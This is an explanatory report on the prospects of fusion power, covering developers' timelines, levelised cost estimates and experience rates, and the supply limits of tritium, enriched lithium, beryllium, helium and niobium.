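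Helion, another American company, has set the earliest date for selling electricity. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with 50 MW from 2028. Its machine fires two rings of plasma into each other and squeezes them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current directly, with no steam turbine. This could lower the gain a plant needs. If Helion recovered 90% of the energy at each step, a plant would break even at a Q of about 0.25 according to the earlier formula, leaving aside losses to X-rays and neutrons. But Helion's chosen fuel, deuterium and helium-3, is much harder to burn than D-T.

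In June 2026 Washington State granted the two licences that Helion needed to start work on the generator building of its Orion plant. They cover the safe handling of radioactive material and emissions to the air, not whether the machine will work. *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant* (Paleja, 2026) reports that Helion has published no peer-reviewed paper demonstrating how its reactor works. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that by September the company was hedging on its target date, although investors raised its latest funding round to $500 million that month.

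ITER is larger, slower and publicly funded. Its designers aim for 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a Q of 10, for several minutes at a time. When the partner governments signed the agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. In 2024, ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034 and D-T operation in 2039. ITER will test small sections of tritium-making blanket but will generate no electricity.

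China is an ITER partner and also has its own fast-growing programme. Engineers in Hefei, the home of EAST, are building a D-T tokamak called BEST, which they plan to complete in 2027 and use for a small demonstration of electricity generation around 2030. In 2025 the government set up a state fusion company with 15 billion yuan (about $2 billion) of capital. Outsiders have less information about this work than about the American companies, so the Chinese dates are harder to check.

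| Machine | What its builders plan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris (Helion) | First net electricity from fusion | Planned for 2024; no public result by February 2026 |
| SPARC (CFS) | Q above 1 | 2027, first planned for 2025 |
| Orion (Helion) | 50 MW for Microsoft | 2028, now less certain |
| BEST (China) | Q above 1, then some electricity | 2027, then about 2030 |
| First plant of TAE (United States) | Commercial electricity | 2031 |
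| ARC (CFS) | 400 MW for the grid | Early 2030s |
| ITER | Q of 10 with D-T fuel | 2039 or later; the 2016 schedule had D-T operation in 2035 |
| STEP (Britain, public) | Prototype power plant | About 2040 |

### Company dates and outside assessments

Economists at DIW Berlin, the German Institute for Economic Research, think the company dates are not credible and expect commercial fusion power to remain several decades away (Dering, Wimmers and colleagues 2026, *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus*). They point out that heat-resistant materials, reliable fuel production and the transfer of energy out of the reactor are all unsolved problems. They also cite the missed forecasts since the 1950s, which have kept putting the breakthrough 20 to 40 years ahead. And they see companies shifting towards products they can sell sooner. The German-American firm Focused Energy, for example, has dropped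 plans for a demonstration reactor and is concentrating on lasers, which it could use to inspect nuclear waste containers.

The technical objections are the strongest part of this case, since no company has answered them with an experiment. The other two arguments are weaker. Past forecasts were wrong partly because governments never funded the machines those forecasts assumed, and stronger magnets are a real change. Companies that sell magnets or lasers may be retreating from power plants, but they may also be raising money to build one. Dering and colleagues contrast the companies with public laboratories that plan for the second half of the century, yet Britain's public STEP project aims for about 2040. Two of the report's senior economists, Claudia Kemfert and Christian von Hirschhausen, are long-standing critics of nuclear power in general, so both sides of this dispute have prior commitments.

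The companies' best argument is that they can overlap steps that public programmes take one at a time. CFS is designing ARC and finding customers for it before SPARC has run. This saves years if SPARC works as predicted, but if it doesn't, CFS will have to redesign a plant whose power it has already sold. Investors seem willing to accept the risk. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and that some scientists find the dates far too optimistic.

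CFS began building SPARC in 2021 for operation in 2025 and now expects 2027, so a four-year job is now expected to take about six. If ARC slips in roughly the same proportion, it will start in the mid-2030s, and it could easily slip further because it is a first plant and has to breed tritium. On this evidence, it seems plausible that a first plant will sell some electricity between 2035 and 2045. Helion seems very unlikely to deliver commercial supply in 2028, because it has published no net electricity result and would need a working power station in about two years.

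### What a successful demonstration would prove

If SPARC reached a Q of 10, it would remove most of the doubt about whether a compact tokamak can produce enough fusion power for a plant. But a ten-second pulse would not show that a plant's walls would last or that it could make its own fuel.

Net electricity from ARC or Orion would be much better evidence, because engineers would have had to capture the energy and run the machine on its own output. The amount would still be tiny, since ARC's 400 MW is about one eight-thousandth of the world's average electricity use. Only years of operating records could show whether fusion is firm power. Fusion would ease the fuel limit only if the blanket made at least as much tritium as the plasma burned, and a plant could sell electricity for some time using bought tritium before anyone knew whether it did.

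We would learn even less about cost and construction speed from a demonstration. France's Phénix breeder reactor first fed electricity to the grid in 1973 and ran, with interruptions, until 2009. It showed that breeders could generate power, but utilities kept buying ordinary reactors because they were cheaper and uranium stayed plentiful.

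## Estimates of what fusion electricity will cost

Utilities would judge fusion plants on cost, as they judged breeder reactors. Their usual measure is levelised cost, the average lifetime cost of each unit of electricity a plant produces. Analysts quote it in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), and $10 per MWh is one cent per kWh.

### Why free fuel does not mean cheap power

A plant's owner pays to build it, to borrow the money, to staff and maintain it, and to fuel it. Leaving out taxes, the levelised cost is

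(K × c + F) ÷ (8.76 × CF) + V.

K is the capital cost per kilowatt: the overnight cost plus interest during construction. F is the yearly cost of staff and maintenance per kilowatt, and V is the cost of fuel and other supplies for each MWh. CF is the capacity factor, a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. One kilowatt running all year produces 8.76 MWh. The remaining term, c, is the share of the capital cost that the owner must pay back each year. It works like a mortgage payment, so with an interest rate r and a life of n years,

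c = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

At 7% over 30 years, c is about 8.1%.

*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) collects the assumptions of 56 fusion cost studies and converts them to 2018 dollars. A first magnetic plant in those studies has an average overnight cost of about $12,600 per kW and takes eight years to build. Interest during construction raises the cost to about $16,200 per kW, which the owner pays back at $1,306 per kW a year. At a capacity factor of 75%, capital alone costs $199 per MWh. Staff, maintenance and supplies add $24 per MWh, and fuel adds 13 cents.

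The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Levelised cost ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|
| None | 223 |
| Fuel costs nothing at all | 223 |
| Capacity factor of 90% | 187 |
| Capacity factor of 50% | 329 |
| Interest at 3% | 134 |
| Interest at 10% | 312 |
| Overnight cost of $7,000 per kW | 135 |

Fission shows that cheap fuel does not guarantee cheap electricity. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual comparison by an American investment bank, puts electricity from a new US fission plant at $175 to $255 per MWh, of which only about $9 is for fuel. Electricity from a gas-fired plant costs far less, even though its fuel costs more than twice as much, because the plant is cheap to build. Raising the cost of capital from 4.2% to 10% increases Lazard's average for fission from $130 to $291 per MWh, but its average for gas only from $74 to $105. Fusion would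 resemble fission in this comparison, with cheap fuel and plants that are expensive to build.

### What the cost studies estimate

Böhnlein and colleagues estimated the levelised cost of fusion electricity from published construction and maintenance costs, without designing a plant. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing one value of each cost at random from the spread of published values, calculating the levelised cost, and repeating this 10,000 times. This gave a range of costs instead of a single figure.

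With interest at 7%, the central estimate for a first magnetic plant is $207 per MWh. The worked example above gave a higher figure because it used the average overnight cost, which a few very expensive designs pull up. For later plants, the average overnight cost falls to about $7,000 per kW. By the tenth plant, the levelised cost is about $115 per MWh for magnetic designs, $110 for inertial ones and $144 for magneto-inertial ones, which squeeze a magnetised plasma as Helion's machine does. These figures are in 2018 dollars and would be about 30% higher in today's money.

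The magneto-inertial estimate rests on only two published construction costs. Of the 99 overnight costs in the collection, 88 are for magnetic designs, mostly tokamaks. Most of the studies date from 1985 to 2015, before anyone had built magnets like SPARC's, so CFS could fairly object that they do not describe its plant. Böhnlein and colleagues also left out the costs of waste, decommissioning and replacing worn parts, partly to avoid counting them twice.

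The more serious problem is that every figure is an engineer's estimate for a plant that nobody has built. Agreement between the studies is weak evidence that they are right, since many use similar methods. American work on fusion costs, for example, began from formulas developed for one family of paper designs called ARIES (Woodruff 2026, *A Costing Framework for Fusion Power Plants*).

Experience with real machines suggests that such estimates run low. The United States abandoned the National Compact Stellarator Experiment after its costs rose far above early figures that outside reviewers had approved. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at Britain's STEP project now raise their estimates according to how far comparable projects overran. As there are no past fusion plants, they use fission plants, space missions,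 large scientific machines and railways. This method is rough, but it is better than assuming that fusion plants will not overrun.

According to Woodruff and colleagues, industry and investor reports typically expect electricity from the first commercial plants in the 2030s to cost $150 to $200 per MWh, falling to $60 to $100 only after long experience. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that funds cost modelling, tells users of its *Cost Model for Fusion Power Plants* to treat the results only as a way of comparing designs, because the model still leaves out some of the costs of a real plant.

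### What a plant must do to pay for itself

Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ask what a fusion plant would have to achieve to make money. In *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, they define an economic version of Q as the income from selling energy divided by the cost of producing it. A plant with an economic Q below 1 loses money however well its plasma performs.

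All the energy from fusion has to pass through the wall around the fuel, so the framework counts income and costs per square metre of wall. Ten quantities determine economic Q, including the fusion power passing through each square metre, how much energy the wall can take before it wears out, how long it takes to replace, and the cost of the plant. The same equations apply to a tokamak or a laser plant of any size.

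In the group's illustrative case, a plant costs $10 million per square metre of wall and sells electricity at $100 per MWh. It breaks even when about 1.9 MW of fusion power passes through each square metre, almost three times ITER's figure. At 3.7 MW it earns 1.5 times its costs, equivalent to a levelised cost of $67 per MWh. The overnight cost would then be $6,000 to $7,000 per kW. The wall would wear out in about ten months, and workers would have five weeks to replace it.

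The $67 estimate depends on generous assumptions. Whyte and colleagues use an interest rate of only 2% after inflation, which they base on the US central bank's inflation target. That target has little to do with what investors charge for a risky new technology. At the 7% that Böhnlein and colleagues use, the same equations give about $97. Halving the wall's life would also raise the cost to about $97, even at 2% interest, and making both changes would raise it to about $132. There is almost no direct evidence of how long such a wall would last, so nobody can yet say which figure is closest.

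The equations also imply a conflict between profit and firm power. A plant makes more money by running at a higher power per square metre of wall, but it then has to shut down more often to replace the wall. At 3.7 MW per square metre, these replacements alone would keep it off for a tenth of the time.

Laser plants would also have a fuel cost, because each target has to be manufactured. At 250 MJ per shot, each target would yield about 28 kWh of electricity, before subtracting what the lasers use. If a target cost $1, targets would add at least $36 per MWh. The studies that Böhnlein and colleagues collected put the fuel cost of inertial plants at $1.11 per MWh, which allows only about three cents per target unless the studies count targets under another cost.

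Whyte and colleagues say they are not predicting costs, and the framework is more useful as a guide to what engineers should improve. Some of them also have a stake in fusion's commercial success. Whyte co-founded CFS, and he and Lo co-founded a firm that advises on fusion investment, as MIT News discloses in *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026).

### How fast the cost could fall

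Nearly every hopeful estimate assumes that plants get cheaper as companies build more of them. The experience rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative installed capacity doubles. In the studies that Böhnlein and colleagues collected, a first magnetic plant costs about $12,600 per kW and a tenth about $6,100. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.3 doublings, so this is a fall of about 20% per doubling. Their simulation gives experience rates of 19.5% for magnetic designs, 20.7% for magneto-inertial ones and 30% for inertial ones. Their abstract gives "more than 30%" for all three, which does not match these results. The magneto-inertial and inertial rates are shaky because the studies had no costs for first plants of those types, so the team had to guess them from the magnetic figures.

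Böhnlein and colleagues think even these rates are too optimistic. Fission's experience rates have ranged from 2% to 15%, depending on the country and design, and in some cases reactors became more expensive as more were built. The team also includes the nuclear critics Kemfert and von Hirschhausen, but here they only compare fusion researchers' own assumptions with the record of the nearest existing technology.

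Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the assumptions in another way in a 2026 paper in *Nature Energy*. Research on innovation links a technology's experience rate to the size and complexity of each unit and how far builders must adapt it to each customer or site. Solar panels are small, simple and identical, so a factory can repeat the same steps millions of times and improve them as it goes. Builders of a large power station get far fewer chances to learn, and some of what they learn does not carry over to the next site.

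Tang's team used expert judgement to place magnetic and laser fusion on these scales, and rated both as very large and extraordinarily complex, with an intermediate need for customisation. Technologies with those characteristics have had experience rates of 2% to 8%, whereas earlier projections for fusion assumed 8% to 20%.

The difference looks small but compounds. Suppose the first ten plants cost $12,600 per kW and the world eventually built about 10,000, which is ten doublings of the number built. The levelised costs below use the assumptions of the first worked example.

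| Experience rate | Overnight cost after ten doublings ($ per kW) | Levelised cost ($ per MWh, 2018 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,300 | 187 |
| 8% | 5,500 | 110 |
| 20% | 1,350 | 45 |

Tang's range of 2% to 8% also raises the estimates for the tenth plant. The plant would cost $9,600 to $11,800 per kW instead of $6,100, and its electricity would cost $170 to $210 per MWh instead of $115.

This is the best available evidence, but it relies on analogy. The experts rated plants that exist only as designs, and the range applies only to the two leading approaches. Tang and colleagues urge researchers to look for other designs with more room for cost reduction.

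### The developers' replies

Fusion companies say that one approach is to build smaller plants, which means more units, and so more practice building them, for the same total output. CFS wants to build "thousands" of plants like ARC, according to the American Nuclear Society.

But small plants lose the savings that come with size. Engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with roughly the 0.6 power of its output. On that rule, twenty plants of 50 MW would cost about 3.3 times as much as one of 1,000 MW. Building twenty times as many units gives 4.3 extra doublings, so developers would need an experience rate of about 24% to match the large plant's cost. Solar panels have achieved a rate close to that. A compact fusion machine might not follow the 0.6 rule, but small fission reactors do not yet look cheap. Lazard's rough figure for those now under development is $214 per MWh.

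Mass-produced magnets are the strongest part of the companies' case. CFS makes its own magnets and says they will lower the cost of tokamaks, according to Power Magazine. A magnet factory can repeat the same steps many times even if each power station is a large one-off project, so magnets might have a much higher experience rate than the plant as a whole.

But magnets are only part of the cost. Woodruff found that for many designs, most of the expense lies outside the fusion machine, in buildings, heat exchangers, the turbine hall and construction management. To reduce it, he discusses standard layouts and modules made in a central factory and assembled on site, remedies much like those fission companies have promised for years.

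Lo, one of the economists behind the MIT framework, notes that sequencing a human genome has become a million times cheaper in about 25 years. He expects fusion to follow the same pattern, "but maybe not to the same degree". By Tang's reasoning, this is a poor comparison because a laboratory can sequence thousands of genomes in the time it takes to build one power station.

Some companies, such as Helion, want to convert fusion energy directly into electricity instead of using a turbine. TAE wants to fuse ordinary hydrogen with boron, which produces very few neutrons. To estimate what such changes could save, we need to know how much of the cost is unrelated to fusion.

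### The part of the cost that fusion cannot change

Even if the fusion machine were free, a plant's owner would still have to pay for buildings, a turbine, electrical equipment, staff and interest. The 1cFE project, which builds open-source cost models, has estimated these remaining costs. Its *Direct Energy Conversion for Fusion* puts them at a minimum of $17 to $18 per MWh for a 1,000 MW plant with a turbine, assuming 7% interest and an 85% capacity factor. On these assumptions, the plant would miss the project's target of one cent per kWh, or $10 per MWh.

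The turbine and its equipment account for only $168 million of this, less than half the cost of the buildings, so removing the turbine helps little. In 1cFE's model, a plant like Helion's saves about $149 million by dropping the turbine and generator, but it needs $593 million of capacitors and other electrical equipment to handle the pulses. Its floor is therefore higher, at $23. A plant using hydrogen-boron fuel still needs a turbine, because at least 83% of the fuel's energy leaves the plasma as X-rays, which heat the walls.

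Direct conversion could still help in other ways. A plant that turns more of its fusion energy into electricity needs a smaller and cheaper fusion machine, and in Helion's case direct conversion may be the only way to produce net electricity. In the 1cFE model, the full cost of a Helion-style plant is $67 per MWh, or about $45 if the plant could make all its own helium-3. But the pulsed equipment has no commercial track record, so these estimates are much less certain than those for a turbine.

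Astera, the institute that supports the project, gives a lower minimum cost of $5 per MWh for fusion with steam turbines. A figure that low presumably requires something like the project's most favourable case: a 2,000 MW plant built in three years, running 95% of the time for 50 years and financed at 3%. Few large power projects of any kind have met all of these conditions.

The floor also makes the 20% row of the earlier table hard to believe. A high experience rate is plausible for the fusion machine but not for the buildings, turbine and electrical equipment, which come to about $650 per kW in 1cFE's model, nearly half of the $1,350 the table gives for the whole plant. Manufacturers have been making steam turbines for more than a century, so another 10,000 plants would not make them much cheaper.

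### How fusion compares with what utilities can buy now

In the table, today's prices are Lazard's estimates for new American plants without subsidies. The figures from Böhnlein and colleagues are in today's money.

| Electricity source | Levelised cost ($ per MWh) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, first magnetic plant | about 270 | Böhnlein and colleagues |
| Fusion, tenth plant | about 145 to 185 | Böhnlein and colleagues |
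| Fusion, first plants in the 2030s | 150 to 200 | Industry reports |
| Fusion, after long experience | 60 to 100 | Industry reports |
| Fusion, MIT illustrative case | 67 | Whyte and colleagues |
| New fission | 175 to 255 | Lazard |
| Solar with storage | 61 to 156 | Lazard |
| Gas, combined cycle | 51 to 129 | Lazard |

The rows assume different financing. Lazard's cost of capital is 7.7% nominal, or a little over 5% after inflation, which is lower than the 7% that Böhnlein and colleagues use. With Lazard's financing, electricity from their tenth magnetic plant would cost about $120 per MWh, well below the cost of new fission and within the ranges for gas and for solar with storage. With Tang's experience rates, however, it would cost about as much as new fission.

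The range for fission comes from one project, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which went far over budget. Lazard's experts think the second reactor cost about 30% less than the first. Fusion supporters could take this as evidence that nuclear builders learn quickly, but two reactors on one site are a small sample, and even the cheaper one came to $175.

Batteries paired with solar plants cannot supply a city through a dark, windless week, so solar with storage is less reliable than firm power. Lazard adds the cost of backup in a separate analysis and finds that renewables remain broadly competitive with gas. The gap between solar with storage and firm power will probably widen as a grid relies more on sun and wind, and a plant that ran reliably in all weather would then be worth a higher price.

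The costs of competing energy sources will also change. Solar power and batteries may well be cheaper by the 2040s, but solar electricity without storage became 6% more expensive in 2025, at $39 per MWh, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF reported by PV Tech (2026). Lazard puts the cost of electricity from new gas plants at its highest in 15 years.

On most of these estimates, fusion would sell electricity at roughly today's prices or above them. It could still be valuable in places with little sun, expensive gas or no wish to build fission plants. Princeton Engineering's *Fusion's future in the U.S. could come down to dollars and cents* estimates that in a favourable American market, fusion could find buyers even at around $7,000 per kW. But fusion at these prices would not make electricity affordable for people who cannot afford it now. That would take a cheap machine,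 a long-lived reactor wall and low interest rates together, and even then the conventional parts of the power station would have to be paid for.

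## Fuel, materials and the speed of construction

Fuel is a negligible part of fusion's cost because a plant burns so little of it. We cannot infer from this that the fuel would last if the whole world ran on fusion, or that industry could produce it fast enough.

### How long the fuels would last

Suppose fusion plants released heat at a steady 20 TW, about the rate of today's primary energy use, or at 100 TW.

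Deuterium would outlast the Sun in either case. One in 6,420 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium, according to Rafelski and Steinmetz, so a tonne of seawater holds about 35 grams and the oceans about 49 trillion tonnes. Making tritium from lithium-6, the lighter of lithium's two natural forms, and fusing it with deuterium releases 22.4 MeV in total. That is about a trillion joules per gram of deuterium, the same figure as in Do the Math's *Nuclear Fusion*. At 20 TW the world would burn about 590 tonnes of deuterium a year, and the oceans' supply would last 83 billion years.

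Lithium would run out much sooner. Each deuterium nucleus needs a tritium nucleus to fuse with, and reactors would make tritium mainly from lithium-6, which accounts for only about 7.5% of lithium atoms. A tonne of natural lithium would supply roughly 0.75 GW of heat for a year, so 20 TW would take about 27,000 tonnes a year, a fifth of what miners produced in 2022. *On the impact of nuclear fusion power plants deployment on selected critical materials consumption* (Dongiovanni, Melese and colleagues, 2025) reports geologists' figures for deposits on land. Reserves, which miners could extract profitably now, come to 22 million tonnes and would last about 820 years at 20 TW. Resources, which also include known deposits that might become worth mining, come to 89 million tonnes and would last about 3,300 years.

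Fast neutrons can also make tritium from lithium-7, the more common isotope, which would extend the fuel supply. But neutrons slow down as they pass through the blanket, and slow neutrons react almost only with lithium-6.

The sea holds about 230 billion tonnes of lithium, far more than the reserves on land and enough for 8.6 million years at 20 TW. Bradshaw, Hamacher and Fischer (2011), in *Is nuclear fusion a sustainable energy form?*, suggest that a supply is effectively limitless if it lasts a few million years, though they admit this threshold is arbitrary. Lithium meets that threshold only because of the sea. Extraction would need little energy compared with what the lithium yields, since the lithium in a tonne of seawater would release about 1,100 kWh of heat and desalinating that tonne takes about 3 kWh. But extraction plants would have to process at least 160 cubic kilometres of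 water a year, about twice the flow of the Rhine. Bradshaw and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to the cost or environmental effects of extraction.

For comparison, ordinary reactors could get 60 to 300 terawatt-years of heat from mined uranium, according to an estimate that Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion*, calls rather pessimistic. That would last 3 to 15 years at 20 TW. Dittmar (2018), in *The Future of Nuclear Energy*, reports a claim that breeder reactors might get 60 to 100 times as much energy from the same uranium, but argues that past breeders made far less new fuel than this requires. He also doubts that either breeders or fusion will ever become commercial. Seawater holds about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, according to a table by the physicist David MacKay that Life Itself reproduces.

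Solar power doesn't use up a finite fuel, so its limit is the land needed to collect sunlight. Fusion plants releasing 20 TW of heat would generate about 8 TW of electricity. Solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre would need 800,000 square kilometres to match that, about 0.5% of the world's land. Matching fusion plants that release 100 TW of heat would take five times as much land.

| Source | Years at 20 TW | Years at 100 TW |
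|---|---|---|
| Deuterium in the oceans | 83 billion | 17 billion |
| Lithium, land reserves | 820 | 160 |
| Lithium, land resources | 3,300 | 670 |
| Lithium in the oceans | 8.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Mined uranium, ordinary reactors | 3 to 15 | 0.6 to 3 |
| Mined uranium, breeders | 180 to 1,500 | 36 to 300 |
| Uranium in the oceans, breeders | about 300,000 | about 60,000 |
| Sunlight | Life of the Sun | Life of the Sun |

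If D-T fusion relied on lithium from land alone, its fuel would last about as long as mined uranium would in breeder reactors. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) estimates that land lithium would last about a thousand years and concludes that D-T fusion would then have no significant advantage over fission. Fusion fuel can fairly be called "limitless" only if seawater lithium proves usable. Still, with several centuries of supply, fuel would not be a constraint on power stations planned today.

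### Tritium, which plants must make for themselves

The immediate fuel problem is tritium. It has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 5.5% of any stock decays each year. Estimates of the world's civil stock range from about 20 kg (RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, 2025) to about 30 kg (CNL, Canada's national nuclear laboratory, 2025). Most of it is a by-product of Canadian fission reactors that use heavy water, in which neutrons turn some of the deuterium into tritium. Canada's 17 reactors can make up to 2 kg a year, while a 30 kg stock loses about 1.6 kg a year to decay.

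A fusion plant supplying 1 GW of electricity would burn about 160 kg of tritium a year, so the whole stock would last about ten weeks. At the Canadian price of $30,000 a gram, a year's fuel would cost $4.8 billion, while the electricity would sell for about $0.9 billion at $100 per MWh. The stock should shrink after 2030 as old reactors close, and Böhnlein and colleagues expect ITER to use most of what remains.

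Fusion plants will therefore have to breed their own tritium. The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium nuclei a plant makes for each one it burns. Since each D-T reaction releases a single neutron, the ratio would be 1 if every neutron hit lithium-6. But some neutrons escape through gaps in the blanket, and steel absorbs others. Each centimetre of steel in the first wall, which faces the plasma, cuts the ratio by 7% to 10%, according to *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (Ward, Pearson and colleagues, 2026). Designers make up the loss with beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast neutron hits them.

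Researchers disagree about how far above 1 the tritium breeding ratio must be. *MANTA* (2024), a design study for a pilot tokamak, puts the minimum at 1.02 and assumes that the plant achieves 1.10. Rafelski and Steinmetz want at least 1.05, and Ward and colleagues think that plants need about 1.2. The ratios that designs are expected to achieve all come from computer models. Experimenters have measured tritium production in small lithium mock-ups, but *Neutron-source fidelity for laser-driven D–D lithium-blanket tritium-breeding tests* (2026) describes breeding-blanket testing as still incomplete. If a blanket designed for a ratio of 1.10 performed 10% worse than its model, the ratio would fall to 0.99 and the plant would run short of fuel.

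### How tritium could limit the number of new plants

A plant also needs some tritium before it can start breeding. A 1 GW plant burns about 0.44 kg a day. If 1% of the tritium fed into a tokamak burned before the pumps removed the rest, the plant would have to feed in 44 kg a day and recycle nearly all of it. If recycling took four hours, about 7 kg would be in the pipes and processing equipment at any moment. If it took one hour, there would be under 2 kg.

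Many published estimates are lower. The MANTA team assumes 440 grams for a much smaller plant. Böhnlein and colleagues found only one cost study that gave a figure, about 200 grams. *Yinsen* (Cohen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design by the American company Maritime Fusion for ships and remote sites, estimates about 0.43 grams per megawatt.

Once a plant runs, its surplus can start others. The doubling time is how long it takes to build up a second start-up stock:

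doubling time = start-up stock ÷ (tritium burned per year × margin),

where the margin is how far the breeding ratio exceeds the minimum. A plant with 1 GW of fusion power, running all year, burns about 56 kg. If it needs 1 kg to start and has a margin of 0.05, it can start another plant after about four months. If it needs 5 kg and has a margin of 0.02, it takes four and a half years.

Designers are optimistic about how quickly a fusion plant can breed enough tritium to start another. Cohen and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 69 days, and the MANTA team expects to produce enough for a new plant every six months. Dongiovanni and colleagues assume five years in their slow scenario, which would let the number of plants grow only fourfold in a decade. Meschini (2024), an MIT researcher, also considers the start-up stock the main factor in how fast fusion could grow, and warns that several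 projects competing for tritium at once could exhaust the reserve.

Engineers could in principle start a plant on deuterium alone, because some deuterium reactions produce tritium. Dongiovanni and colleagues report that this would take hundreds of plasma pulses, and Böhnlein and colleagues call it impractical. Tritium would hold back only the first few plants if the optimistic doubling times are right, but it would hold back the industry for decades if the five-year figure is right.

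### Lithium-6 and mercury

Ward and colleagues identify a harder problem, which is the amount of lithium needed to fill the blanket. A plant that releases 1 GW of heat burns only about 100 kg of lithium a year, but a demonstration plant would hold about 50 tonnes of lithium-6 in its blanket. A commercial plant would need about 100 tonnes, because a second blanket would have to be ready while workers reprocessed the first. The blanket has to be about a metre thick, so it holds about a thousand times as much lithium as the plant burns in a year.

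Most designs also need lithium enriched from its natural 7.5% lithium-6 to between 30% and 90%. Almost nobody produces it for civil use, and Pearson (2022), one of Ward's co-authors, describes the supply as "practically zero".

Ward and colleagues estimate that 100 tonnes would cost $500 million at $5,000 per kg, a quarter of the overnight cost of a $2 billion plant. Interest at 7% would add about $20 per MWh at their assumed 20% overall efficiency. Small quantities now cost about $50,000 per kg.

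The only proven industrial method of enriching lithium uses mercury. Lithium-6 binds to mercury slightly more readily than lithium-7, so operators pass a lithium solution and liquid mercury past each other many times, and each pass enriches the lithium a little. The United States used this process to make material for nuclear weapons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Between 1953 and 1963 the plant there made about 100 tonnes of lithium-6 using 11,000 tonnes of mercury, and it lost about a tenth of the mercury, causing serious pollution. Based on that record, supplying one commercial fusion plant over ten years would tie up 3,000 to 10,000 tonnes of mercury. The world mines about 2,000 tonnes a year, mostly in China, and an international treaty, the Minamata Convention, restricts mercury production and trade.

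Ward and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- **New enrichment methods.** Researchers have proposed lasers, chemicals called crown ethers and even microalgae, but nobody has publicly demonstrated any of them at scale. The British government's fusion agency is funding six companies to develop alternatives.
- **Smaller blankets.** Designers could treat enriched lithium as a major cost and choose more compact reactors that need less of it.
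- **A separate "fusion grade".** Lithium-6 is also a weapons material, so most countries control its export. A lower enrichment limit for power plants would make it easier for inspectors to spot misuse.
- **Natural lithium.** This would avoid enrichment altogether, but the blanket would make less tritium.

The last remedy would help most, but it is also the riskiest. In one blanket design that Ward and colleagues cite, enriching lithium to 60% raises the breeding ratio by about a quarter. Without that gain, a ratio of 1.15 would fall to about 0.92, and the plant would run out of fuel. Rafelski and Steinmetz, by contrast, say that plants will not need to separate the isotopes, because fast neutrons can breed tritium from lithium-7, but they give no blanket design to support this. Ward and colleagues think that machines with thinner walls, or no solid first wall, have the best chance. The Yinsen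 design takes a middle course, with lithium enriched to 30% and a calculated breeding ratio of about 1.1.

Pearson co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, a company that develops breeding blankets, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the main figures come from a weapons programme that actually ran, so they are among the most reliable in this discussion of fuel.

### Beryllium, helium and niobium

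Beryllium is the scarcest material in the leading designs. Bradshaw and colleagues considered 2,760 plants, enough to supply 30% of the world's electricity in their scenario. They found that the first blankets would need 331,000 tonnes of beryllium, compared with known resources of 80,000 tonnes, as quoted in *Capture efficiency*, a fusion forum post by Ashtorak.

More recent figures are no better. Dongiovanni and colleagues estimate that a plant supplying 1.33 GW of electricity would need 787 tonnes, nearly five years of world production. Known resources of 100,000 tonnes would be enough for fewer than 130 such plants. Dongiovanni's team also puts fusion's total demand at only about 7% of resources, which is hard to reconcile with its fast scenario of more than 700 plants of that size.

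Lead is plentiful and could replace beryllium. But the European lead blanket needs lithium enriched to 90%, compared with 60% for the beryllium one, so the change would make the enrichment problem worse. Some designs, including Yinsen, use a molten salt instead, but the salt contains beryllium. The United States is the leading supplier of beryllium, according to SCSP's *Fusion Supply Chain Report* (2025), so other countries would depend on American exports.

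Helium cools the superconducting magnets in most large designs. According to Bradshaw and Hamacher, in *Nuclear fusion and the helium supply problem*, a plant would hold about 60 tonnes and lose about 2.2 tonnes a year. Filling 2,760 plants would take 2% of known helium resources, but their yearly losses would equal a fifth of world production in 2011. Fusion also makes helium, which could replace up to about a quarter of what a plant loses. As a last resort, plants could extract helium from the air, using about 1% of their output.

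Many magnets also contain niobium. Dongiovanni and colleagues estimate that a large plant would need up to 458 tonnes. At that amount, building 200 plants a year would take about a third more niobium than miners produced in 2022. Known reserves would last, but mines would have to expand. Magnets like those of CFS use a superconductor that contains no niobium. It also works at higher temperatures, which should reduce the need for liquid helium.

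### Fusing deuterium alone

A plant that fused only deuterium would need no lithium and no breeding blanket. Two deuterium nuclei are about equally likely to fuse into helium-3 and a neutron or into tritium and a proton. If the helium-3 and tritium then fuse with more deuterium, six deuterium nuclei release about 43 MeV in all. With this cycle, the deuterium in the oceans would last about 27 billion years at 20 TW.

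The difficulty with other fuels is their low power. At the same plasma pressure, D-T gives about a hundred times as much power per cubic metre as any of them, according to *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024). At ITER's planned pressure, D-T yields about 0.6 MW per cubic metre, so producing 1 GW of heat takes about 1,700 cubic metres of plasma. Deuterium alone would take about 170,000 cubic metres, roughly 200 times the volume of ITER's plasma. Designers could instead raise the pressure tenfold, but that would take magnetic fields about three times as strong. A deuterium plasma would also have to be hotter, so it would lose more energy as X-rays.

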